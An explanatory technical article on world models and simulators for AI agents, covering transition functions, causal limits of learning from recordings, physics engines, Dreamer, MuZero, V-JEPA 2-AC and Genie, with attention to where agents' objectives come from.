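# World models and simulators for AI agents, and the problem of choosing what they should aim for

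## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model predicts how an environment will change. In artificial intelligence, the term usually means a program that takes a description of a situation and an action, and predicts what the action would lead to. Robots, self-driving cars and software agents can query such a program before they act or practise inside it, and engineers can use it to test them. Hand-built physics simulators have long served the same purposes. Predictions do not rank outcomes, so an agent also needs an objective, which determines which outcomes are better than others. How far to trust the predictions and where the objective should come from are separate problems, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

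### The basic terms

*From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial by Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), uses the example of a robot clearing a dinner table. The *state* is everything about the scene that matters for the task at a given moment, including where each plate is, how full each glass is and how the robot's arm is bent. The robot rarely has access to the full state. It has *observations*, such as a camera image in which a bowl hides a fork. An *action* is anything the robot can do in one step. This is typically a command to its joints, but Zhang and colleagues also count more abstract actions, up to an instruction in plain language.

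The *transition function*, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$, given the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$. If the robot pushes a glass, the function might assign 0.95 to the glass sliding and 0.05 to it tipping over. States, actions and a transition function together make up a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the probability of the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier.

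A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick actions from what it observes. Because a single image can hide much of the scene, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the policy over the whole history of observations and actions. A robot that saw a fork before a bowl covered it can then still reach for the fork. A *reward* is a number attached to what happens at a step, such as +1 for a plate in the sink and −5 for a broken one. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward. Often a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a plate that reaches the sink ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as one that reaches it now.

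A world model is used in place of the transition function. It can predict many steps ahead by using each prediction as the input to the next. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a *rollout*. An error at the second step therefore becomes part of the input to the third. Many models predict a *latent state*, a compressed internal description of the scene, at each step instead of an image.

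### What usually follows, and what follows if the agent acts

A model trained on thousands of videos of people clearing tables can become good at predicting the next frame from the frames so far. It needs no record of what anyone's muscles were doing, which is an advantage because video without such records is abundant. But as Zhu points out, its prediction averages over whatever the people in the videos tended to do. A robot choosing between two or three possible actions needs a separate prediction for each. An *action-conditioned* model takes the action as an input, so different actions give different predicted futures.

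Even that may not be enough. Suppose half the glasses on the table are full and half are nearly empty, and the nearly empty ones never spill. A full glass spills 30% of the time when carried with two hands and 60% of the time with one. People are careful, so they use two hands for 90% of the full glasses but only 10% of the others. If the recording doesn't show how full each glass was, it will show spills in 27% of two-handed carries and only 6% of one-handed ones. A model that fits this recording perfectly will lead the robot to use one hand. Yet a robot that chose its grip without regard to the contents would spill 15% of the time with two hands and 30% with one.

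Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, writes the quantity the robot needs as $P(Y \mid H, do(A=a))$, the probability of outcome $Y$, given the history $H$, if something outside the recorded process sets the action to $a$. A recording yields this only if nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and its result, and every action under consideration occurs in the recording in comparable situations. More footage does not help, since Yu's analysis already assumes the learner knows the true distribution the recordings come from. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments and shows that any learner restricted to recordings must fall short of the best policy in at least one of them. One informative experiment can remove the shortfall. This proves only that such environments exist, and how many real kitchens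 resemble them is an open question. But it shows why a robot that sometimes tries both grips itself can learn things that no collection of video contains.

The same analysis applies to a popular kind of robot policy that first predicts the future and then infers the action that goes with it. Yu proves that if such a policy learns perfectly, and only from recorded demonstrations, it chooses each action with the same probability as a policy that copies the demonstrators directly. Predicting the future may still make the policy easier to train, but the agent is planning only when it compares the futures of several possible actions.

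### Simulators from physics and simulators from data

A transition function can be built from known physics or learned from experience. To build one from physics, a programmer specifies masses, shapes and friction, and the computer solves the equations of motion. According to Zhang and colleagues, fitting such a simulator to a real room typically involves reconstructing the scene in three dimensions, replaying recorded interactions in the simulator, and adjusting its parameters so that its behavior matches the recording. To learn one from experience, a neural network trains on records of what had happened so far, what the agent did, and what it observed next. Training adjusts the network to assign as high a probability as it can to the observations that actually came next.

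The border between the two is blurry. Control engineers have long chosen an equation such as $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \text{noise}$, based on physics or for convenience, and then estimated the matrices $A$ and $B$ from data.

Whether a hand-coded or a learned simulator is better depends on how much of the environment's behavior one can write down as rules. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, calls hand-coded simulators brittle because their rendered images and simulated physics differ from real ones. A policy that works in the simulator may therefore fail outside it, and this difference in performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*. A learned simulator can pick up effects that nobody thought to program, but it has little information about situations unlike its training data.

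Whether a neural network or an explicit simulator is faster depends on the scene, so speed doesn't settle the choice between them either. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, observe that a network takes the same time to make a prediction however complicated the scene is, whereas explicit simulation slows down as the scene grows. For a simple scene, a large video model can still be slower than a lightweight physics engine. Robot control typically allows less than a tenth of a second per decision, but a high-fidelity generator may need minutes for one rollout.

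### Three uses, and where the objective enters

The most direct use is to compare actions before taking one. The robot considers several sequences of actions, rolls each out in the model, scores the predicted results and picks the best sequence. It then carries out only the first action, looks at the table again and starts over, so that new observations keep correcting the model's errors. Engineers call this procedure *model predictive control*. In Zhu's version, the score is the distance between the predicted latent state, a fixed number of steps ahead, and the latent state of the goal, such as a picture of a clear table. The planner searches for the actions that make this distance as small as possible.

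The score is separate from the model, so the same predictions can lead to different choices. Suppose the model predicts that carrying all four plates in one stack takes 20 seconds and breaks a plate one time in ten, while making two trips takes 40 seconds and breaks nothing. If the objective counts only seconds, the robot should carry the stack. If it also adds a 300-second penalty for a broken plate, the stack averages 50 seconds, penalty included, and the robot should make two trips.

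A second use of a world model is to train a policy on imagined experience, which avoids a slow search at every step. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and the loop repeats for as many simulated episodes as the computer can run. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its reward, and the trained policy can then act without the model. Each episode needs a reward signal, which a prediction of where the plates end up does not contain. Zhu names two sources for this signal, a reward predictor learned from data and an outside evaluator such as a vision-language model. A vision-language model is a network that takes in images and text, so it could judge whether the table looks clear.

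Yang argues for this second use because learning by acting in the real world can be slow or dangerous. In games, mathematics and coding, an agent can try and fail quickly and safely, and Yang credits the superhuman results there largely to that. A robot has to wait for its motors, and an agent that does machine-learning engineering may wait days for a single action, because the action is to train a model. Fast actions can also be dangerous, as when an agent practising on someone's live computer account moves real money. Yang would therefore have agents do most of their learning in a world model and act in the real world occasionally, to collect data that improves both the agent and the model. The proposal depends on the model being accurate in the situations the policy reaches, and as the policy improves, it may reach situations that the original data never covered.

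The third use comes after training. An engineer can test a finished policy, however it was produced, by letting it act inside the model from many starting scenes and averaging the results. This is an easy check to run before the policy handles real dishes. The objective here determines what counts as a pass. In some of the robotics work that Yang describes, a vision-language model rates the videos that the world model generates. Two things can then go wrong independently. The world model may show a plate landing safely when it would really have slipped, or the vision-language model may pass a video in which the plate went into the bin.

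Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive and the planner normative. They want the two kept separate so that when a robot breaks a plate, its engineers can tell whether it mispredicted the fall or had an objective that did not count breakage, since the two faults need different repairs. A separate model can also be reused, because a robot that clears tables and one that lays them can use the same predictions.

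Definitions differ on whether a world model includes a reward model. Yang's includes a model of rewards and a model of which tasks are likely to come up, and *OpenWorldLib* (2026) describes the typical definition as combining a reward model with the transition function. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, does not count a reward model on its own as a world model, because it summarises how good a situation is but not how the situation changes. The disagreement is mostly about which components to group under the name. Yang's own formula has separate terms for the reward model and the transition model, and both draw on the same logs of past interactions, which record rewards as well as what the agent saw and did.

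### Where the idea came from, and what people now mean by it

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it. He compared this to the designers of the *Queen Mary* testing a model in a tank, which was cheaper than testing a full-size liner. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Richard Sutton reported results with Dyna, which he tried on a navigation task. A program using Dyna alternates between learning from the world and learning from its own learned model of the world. In his 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton conceded that such models are "ofttimes incorrect". *World Models*, by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018), combined a network that compresses each image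 into a short code, a second network that predicts the next code, and a separate controller that chooses the actions.

Since then the term has spread, but researchers don't agree on what it means. Chu and colleagues note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether an agent performs better with it, so two papers can both report progress on "world models" with results that can't be compared. *World Models* (2026), a survey distinct from Ha and Schmidhuber's paper of the same name, proposes separate names for models that forecast the results of actions and models that generate realistic sights and sounds. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes systems that only produce plausible video from the definition. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever used the term more broadly in 2023, saying that training a large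 language model is itself "learning a world model", according to Mint. The narrow sense is the useful one for an agent, because only a model that responds to actions can help it choose between them.

In their survey, Chu and colleagues classify world models by capability instead of architecture. A *predictor*, the first level, is accurate one step ahead but may not stay accurate over many steps. A *simulator*, the second level, produces rollouts good enough to base decisions on. These rollouts must stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly to a changed action, and obey the rules of their domain, so that cups do not fall through tables. A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. For example, it may produce a smooth, physically plausible video that is the same whatever the robot does. An easy way to check for this is to start twice from the same scene, change one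 action, and compare the futures, but they find that evaluations pay much less attention to whether rollouts respond to actions than to the other two conditions.

The third level, the *evolver*, revises its own model when predictions keep failing. In a hypothetical example from the survey by Chu and colleagues, a robot repeatedly drops an object although its planner predicted success. Force-sensor readings show that the model's friction estimate for smooth cylinders is wrong. The system corrects the estimate, adds a gentle test squeeze before each grasp, and then replays other tasks to check that the correction has not worsened its handling of other materials. A single system can also move between levels, predicting one step ahead while it wipes a table and simulating further ahead to plan a route around a chair.

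## Physics engines and compact learned models

A simulator can be useful to an agent without reproducing everything about a scene, and designers have made very different choices about what to keep. A physics engine tracks the position and velocity of every object. Dreamer, from Google DeepMind, keeps a compact representation from which it can reconstruct the camera image and predict the reward. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, does not reconstruct the image and predicts only what helps it choose a move. V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, predicts features that a video network has learned to extract. None of these systems set its own objective, and who supplied it varies.

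### Physics engines

A physics engine describes the world as a list of numbers, such as the position, orientation and velocity of each object and the angle and speed of each robot joint. Actions enter as forces. A policy may output the torque for each motor, or it may output target joint angles, which a simple controller converts into torques. The engine then moves time forward by a small step $\Delta t$, typically a few thousandths of a second or less, and runs the same loop over and over:

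1. It finds every place where two objects touch.
2. It works out the total force $F_t$ on each object from gravity, the motors and the contacts.
3. It divides the force by the object's mass $m$ and updates the velocity: $v_{t+1} = v_t + (F_t/m)\,\Delta t$.
4. It moves the object: $x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}\,\Delta t$.

For a robot arm, a matrix takes the place of $m$, because turning one joint drags the others along.

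Most of the difficulty comes from contact between objects. If $d$ is the gap between a glass and the table and $f_n$ is the force pressing them apart, then $d \ge 0$ (they can't overlap), $f_n \ge 0$ (the table can push but not pull), and $d \cdot f_n = 0$ (there is no force unless they touch). The friction force $f_t$ resists sliding up to a limit, $|f_t| \le \mu f_n$, where the coefficient $\mu$ depends on the two materials. In a stack of plates, every contact force depends on the others, so the engine has to solve for all of them together. Many engines save time by accepting an approximate solution, for instance one in which objects overlap slightly.

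Small errors in $\mu$ can change the outcome. Suppose a robot pushes a 0.3-kilogram glass sideways with a force of 2 newtons. The table presses up on the glass with about 2.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.4, friction can resist with at most 1.2 newtons, and the glass slides away at an acceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. If $\mu$ is 0.7, friction can match the push and the glass stays still. The engine computes both cases correctly, but someone has to give it the real table's $\mu$, which a spilled drink can change.

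*Domain randomization* is a way of training a policy without knowing the answer. At the start of each practice episode, the engine draws the unknown quantities at random from ranges that an engineer has chosen. These might include friction, masses, motor strength, delays, lighting and the position of the camera. If $\xi$ stands for one such draw and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution over draws, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

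$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\right].$$

A policy trained only at $\mu = 0.4$ would not need to learn to push harder than 2 newtons. Training with $\mu$ anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 means the policy must also handle glasses that don't move at that force. A policy with memory can do better still by nudging the glass and adjusting to how far it moved.

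In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng and colleagues used this method to train an arm to push a puck to a target. The policy was trained entirely in simulation and did about as well on a real arm. But the method depends on the ranges the engineer chooses. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real table, and ranges that are too wide may make the policy needlessly cautious. No range covers an effect for which the engine has no parameter, such as a sticky ring under the glass. The ranges also affect the policy's objective, because the policy is trained to maximize average reward over them. If slippery tables are rare in $p(\xi)$, a policy that breaks glasses on them can still have a high average.

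*A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, ReDRAW, which first learns a latent world model in simulation. It then learns to correct that model's predictions using a limited amount of experience in the real environment. The real recordings contain no rewards, so the objective has to come from the simulation.

Writing a reward is unusually easy in a physics engine. The engine stores the exact coordinates of every object, so in a simulated kitchen, a programmer can write one line of code that awards +1 for a plate inside the sink. A real robot would first have to detect the plate. In both cases, a person chooses the goal of putting plates in the sink.

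### Dreamer

Dreamer learns its simulator from experience and then trains a policy inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. At each step, an *encoder* compresses the current image $x_t$ into a discrete code $z_t$. A recurrent network, meaning one that carries a memory from step to step, updates that memory $h_t$ from what came before:

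$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The action enters through this formula. Another network, the dynamics predictor, predicts the new code from $h_t$ alone. This makes rollouts possible, because when there is no camera image, the model can use the predicted code in place of the encoder's and continue to the next step.

$h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state, from which three other networks reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode continues. Training penalizes errors in all three outputs. It also penalizes the mismatch between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's prediction of that code, using one loss term to adjust the predictor, with a weight of 1, and another to adjust the encoder, with a weight of 0.1. The encoder's weight is smaller because an encoder that adapted too readily to the predictor could produce the same code for every image,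 which would be perfectly predictable but useless. As a further safeguard, both terms stop affecting training once the mismatch falls below about 1.44 bits.

The policy, or *actor*, never needs to practise on images. Starting from a latent state that Dreamer has stored from real play, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the two continue for 16 steps. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the total reward still to come after any state. Dreamer combines the two sources in a target $G_t$ that it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

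$$G_t = r_t + c_t\,\gamma\,[\lambda\,G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t].$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and $v_t$ is the critic's estimate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the target relies mostly on the predicted rewards within the rollout, and at the last step entirely on the critic. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to favor actions that raise them. In the real environment, Dreamer samples actions from the actor without looking ahead.

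Hafner and colleagues wanted one configuration to work on every task, which is hard when rewards range from a single point in one game to hundreds of thousands in another. Part of their solution is to have networks predict $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$ instead of a large number $x$, so 10,000 becomes about 9.2. They also divide large returns by their typical spread before training the actor, so the same small bonus for trying varied actions suits every task.

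DreamerV3 used these fixed settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. It beat PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that has no world model, in all eight domains. It also matched or beat most of the specialized methods. On the mazes, it outscored two earlier agents that had ten times as much experience. But EfficientZero scored higher on a test that allows only about two hours of Atari play, although EfficientZero used a different procedure for resetting levels.

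The best-known result is in *Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig up materials and craft tools from them. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of DreamerV3 from scratch, and each found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. None of the methods they compared it with found any. Training ran for nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel, so Dreamer accumulated several times more than nine days of play. Scientific American (2025) instead reported that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, against 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human.

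Even then, the trained agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had also made the game somewhat easier. Crafting a tool took one abstract action, and they sped up block breaking because a policy that picks its actions partly at random can hardly hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row.

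People also chose Dreamer's goal of obtaining a diamond. The reward structure came from MineRL, a research competition that had set out 12 milestones, from a log through planks, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues gave +1 the first time an agent reached each milestone in an episode, subtracted 0.01 for each heart of health lost, and added 0.01 for each heart restored. The intermediate milestones probably mattered a great deal. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997 and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. A player needs about 20 minutes to reach a diamond, and over that time the discount would shrink a lone reward for the diamond to practically nothing.

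An experiment by Hafner and colleagues on 14 tasks bears on how far a world model depends on its objective. In one run they stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state, and in another they stopped image reconstruction from doing so. Removing reconstruction hurt performance far more, so most of what made the latent state useful came from predicting what the world looks like. That prediction requires no reward, though the actor still needed one. Li and colleagues point to DayDreamer, which applied the same design to physical robots. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents a successor, Dreamer 4, that learned to obtain diamonds purely from recorded play.

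### MuZero

MuZero takes the opposite approach to the latent state by having no decoder. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state $s^0$. A second predicts the reward and next hidden state from a hidden state and an action. A third takes any hidden state and outputs a *value*, which estimates total future reward, and a policy, which assigns a probability to each move.

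To train these networks, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position, and rolls the model forward five steps using the recorded moves. At each step, training adjusts the networks so that the predicted reward matches the reward the game gave, the predicted value matches what followed (in a board game, the final result), and the predicted policy matches the moves that a search favored when the program played that position. Training doesn't compare the hidden state with an image or a board, so the hidden state can leave out any detail that doesn't affect rewards, values or moves. Researchers call this property value equivalence.

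MuZero chooses moves with a tree search. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move. On every pass, the search walks down from the root, at each state $s$ taking the action $a$ with the highest value of roughly

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far below that action, $P$ is the probability from the policy network, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. When the walk reaches a branch that the search has not yet explored, the model predicts one new hidden state, its reward and its value, and the search updates the averages along the path.

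For example, let $c$ be 1.25, and suppose the search has tried one move 15 times with an average value of 0.50 and another move once with a value of 0.55. The policy network gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first scores $0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75$ and the second $0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05$, so the next pass tries the second move. After a fixed number of passes, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. The visit counts also become the training target for the policy network. The search improves the policy, and the better policy directs later searches to more promising moves.

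MuZero doesn't have the game's rules during its search, so it has to predict what a move will lead to. But the games still supply the objective. The rules of chess determine who has won, and each Atari game keeps a score that its designers devised.

MuZero's results are now mostly of historical interest. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, DreamerV3 does better overall and needs a fraction of the computation, though the better model varies by game. In the preprint's tables, MuZero scores 799 in Breakout against DreamerV3's 384, but 100 in Private Eye against DreamerV3's 26,432.

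### V-JEPA 2-AC

Dreamer and MuZero learned each task from rewards over many attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC can attempt a task it has never practised if given a picture of the desired result. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages in *V-JEPA 2*, using actions only in the second.

In the first stage, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides patches of a clip, and a predictor fills in the features that an encoder would extract from those patches, rather than their pixels. The aim is to learn what is predictable, such as the path of a moving ball, without using capacity on what is not, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Collapse is a risk here too, because an encoder that gave identical features for everything would be trivial to predict. To prevent this, the target features come from a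 slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, recorded by its operators for the public dataset Droid. An action consists of seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position (three), orientation (three) and opening (one) over a quarter of a second. The predictor takes the features of the frames so far, the gripper's state and the action, and outputs the features of the next frame. Training also included two-step rollouts, which expose the predictor to some of its own errors. It used no rewards or task labels, and the data included failed attempts. The features take up about 360,000 numbers per frame, more than the 256-by-256-pixel image they come from. The saving comes from leaving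 out what is hard to predict, not from using fewer numbers.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The encoder turns it into goal features $z_g$, and planning means finding the actions $a_{1:T}$ whose predicted features come closest to them:

$$\min_{a_{1:T}} \; \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $P$ is the predictor, rolled out for $T$ steps from the gripper's current state $s_k$ and the current features $z_k$. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences.

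There are far too many possible action sequences to try them all, so the planner uses the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Start with a bell curve for each number in each action, centred on zero.
2. Draw several hundred action sequences from these curves.
3. Roll each one out in the model and measure how far the predicted features are from the goal.
4. Keep the few best sequences and discard the rest.
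5. Move each bell curve to the average of the survivors and set its width to their spread.
6. Repeat from step 2, several times in all, then take the centres of the final curves as the plan.

An example with one number shows how quickly this search converges. Suppose the gripper needs to move 8 centimetres to the right, and the first five samples are −9, −2, 3, 7 and 12. The best two are 7 and 12, so the next curve is centred at 9.5 with a width of 2.5. If that curve yields 5, 7.5, 9, 11 and 13, the best two are 7.5 and 9, and the centre moves to 8.25 with a width of 0.75. As in other model predictive control, the robot then carries out one action and plans again.

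Replanning compensates for a good deal of model error. In one reaching task that Assran and colleagues examined, the correct move was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the model gave its best score to a move of about 5 centimetres. The arm can still reach its target because it replans after each new picture and moves again in the right direction. The gripper ended within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tasks for which they plotted its path.

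They then tested the system on arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and had additional training on all of Droid. Each figure below averages ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
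| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The model outperforms Octo by a wide margin on most tasks that involve an object, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate of any single success rate. A 65% success rate in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The model even did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp.

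Assran and colleagues also ran the same planner with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to take actions. On one graphics card, the planner took 4 minutes to choose each action with Cosmos, using 80 samples per round, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, using 800. With Cosmos, it reached target positions in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. The comparison shows that V-JEPA 2-AC is more useful when time is limited, but not which model predicts more accurately, since the planner had a tenth as many candidates to choose from with Cosmos.

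In that comparison the planner looked just one action ahead, and people did much of the remaining planning. For the pick-and-place tasks they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system worked toward these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way each action will move the arm. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are difficult, since errors accumulate over a rollout and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. They would also like people to be able to state goals in words. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has proposed a broader design in which a separate cost module scores outcomes, whereas this system scores them against a photograph.

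### Successors in 2026

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photographs and asked how much a bigger model would help. They trained predictors of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot actions, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had, from 12 kinds of robot. To measure prediction error, they replayed recorded actions in each model and compared nine predicted steps with what the cameras had recorded. The best achievable error followed a curve,

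$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $E$ is a floor that more computation can't lower, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models closely, with about a third of the error of an ordinary power law.

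Lower prediction error did not necessarily lead to better plans. In a simulated kitchen, Zholus and colleagues put an appliance between the gripper and its target, so that moving straight toward the goal would fail. Among models trained only on two-step rollouts, size showed no clear benefit, and the 300-million-parameter model did better than the billion-parameter one. When the final phase of training used ten-step rollouts and some sharper images, results improved steadily with computation. Models below 300 million parameters still left the gripper stuck on the wrong side of the appliance, while larger ones moved it around the obstacle. The change also lowered the estimated floor $E$, so the floor seems to depend on the training recipe rather than being a fixed limit of the approach.

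On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 65% to 80% on pick-and-place, but in different setups, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, the gap is consistent with the suspicion that V-JEPA 2-AC's success depended heavily on the intermediate photographs. A text-instructed policy called $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but never lifted an object on request, which Zholus and colleagues tentatively attribute to the rarity of words like "lift" in its training data. RoboJEPA avoids that problem because its goal is an image, but a person had to stage the outcome first to make that image, running the arm through a preset motion and positioning the object by hand.

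*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points out that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC relies purely on vision, with no explicit physical constraints. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, address the related weakness that features good for predicting video may lack information a robot needs. They train the model to recover the action from the features before and after it, and to match those features to the robot's physical position and motion. Matching the features to position and motion improved planning on all four of their benchmark tasks, with success rates of 100%, 98% and 87% on three of them.

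*Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes its predictions around separate objects. In simulated robot-arm tasks with up to two goal images each, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model. With Slot-JEPA's predictor, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 58.3% of the time, so the predictor accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The difference was largest on a placing task, where Slot-JEPA succeeded in 76.7% of attempts and V-JEPA 2.1 in none.

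## Video generators and language models as simulators

Dreamer and MuZero learn a separate model for each game they play. Video generators and language models are trained on much broader data, such as thousands of hours of footage or a large share of the internet's text, so one model can simulate many kinds of situations. But an ordinary video generator just continues a clip plausibly, and a language model continues a text. To use either as a simulator, an engineer has to make its predictions depend on the agent's actions.

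### How a video model becomes interactive

An interactive video model produces one frame at a time and receives an action as input before each new frame. Predicting every pixel would be slow, so a *tokenizer* first compresses each frame, either into tokens from a fixed codebook or into a short list of real numbers. A second network, the *dynamics model*, uses the compressed frames so far and the latest action to predict the next compressed frame. The tokenizer turns this back into a picture, and the new frame joins the history used for the next prediction.

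Most video comes without any record of actions. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, infer them from the video itself. Their *latent action model* has an encoder $E$, which sees the frames so far and also the next one, and a decoder $D$, which sees only the frames so far and a code from the encoder:

$$\tilde a_t = E(x_1, \dots, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = D(x_1, \dots, x_t, \tilde a_t).$$

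Training pushes the decoder's guess $\hat x_{t+1}$ toward the real next frame. The code $\tilde a_t$ is the decoder's only information about the future, so the encoder learns to put into it whatever best explains the change. In Genie the code has eight possible values, or three bits. A compressed frame takes roughly 900 tokens of ten bits each, so the encoder can't pass the whole frame through the code, which only has room for something like "the character moved left".

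After training, the encoder and decoder are no longer needed. A player picks one of the eight codes, and the dynamics model generates the next frame. The codes have no labels, but Bruce and colleagues found that each one keeps its meaning from scene to scene. They compare using the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller. When they trained a smaller model on robot videos without the recorded actions, it learned codes that moved the arm down, up and left.

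A latent action is a guess about what changed, which may differ from what the player did. If an enemy tends to jump whenever the player runs, one latent action may cover both. Bruce and colleagues tested latent actions on CoinRun, a simple platform game that was almost certainly absent from the training data. They labelled videos of expert play with latent actions, trained a policy to predict the expert's latent action, and used a small set of real button presses to translate latent actions into buttons. With 200 such samples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's actual actions. That is good evidence for a game with few buttons and one character to control, but a robot hand among moving people would be much harder. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) rebuilt Genie with a variant that takes the agent's true actions,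 which avoids the uncertainty of inferring them when real actions are available.

### From Genie to Genie 4

The first Genie had 10.7 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. It generated about one frame a second and could refer back to only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. If something was off screen for longer than that, the model had to generate it from scratch.

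Memory has been the main difficulty ever since. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs behind Genie, so there is no stored record of where the trees are. Several times a second, the model has to recover a tree's position from a growing history of frames. Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* from Decart and Etched, doesn't have enough memory to keep its world consistent. Willison (2024) noted that a player who looks straight up at the sky and back down finds a new world. Genie 2, which DeepMind released in December 2024, turned any image into a three-dimensional scene and could remember parts of it. Its theoretical limit was 60 seconds, but Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reported that the model often started to hallucinate much sooner.

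Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3*, a model that runs in real time at 24 frames a second and 720p resolution. They said its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. A user can also trigger events, such as a change in the weather, by typing them while the world is running. To test the model with an agent, they gave goals to SIMA, DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional games, which sent navigation commands to Genie 3 without sharing the goals.

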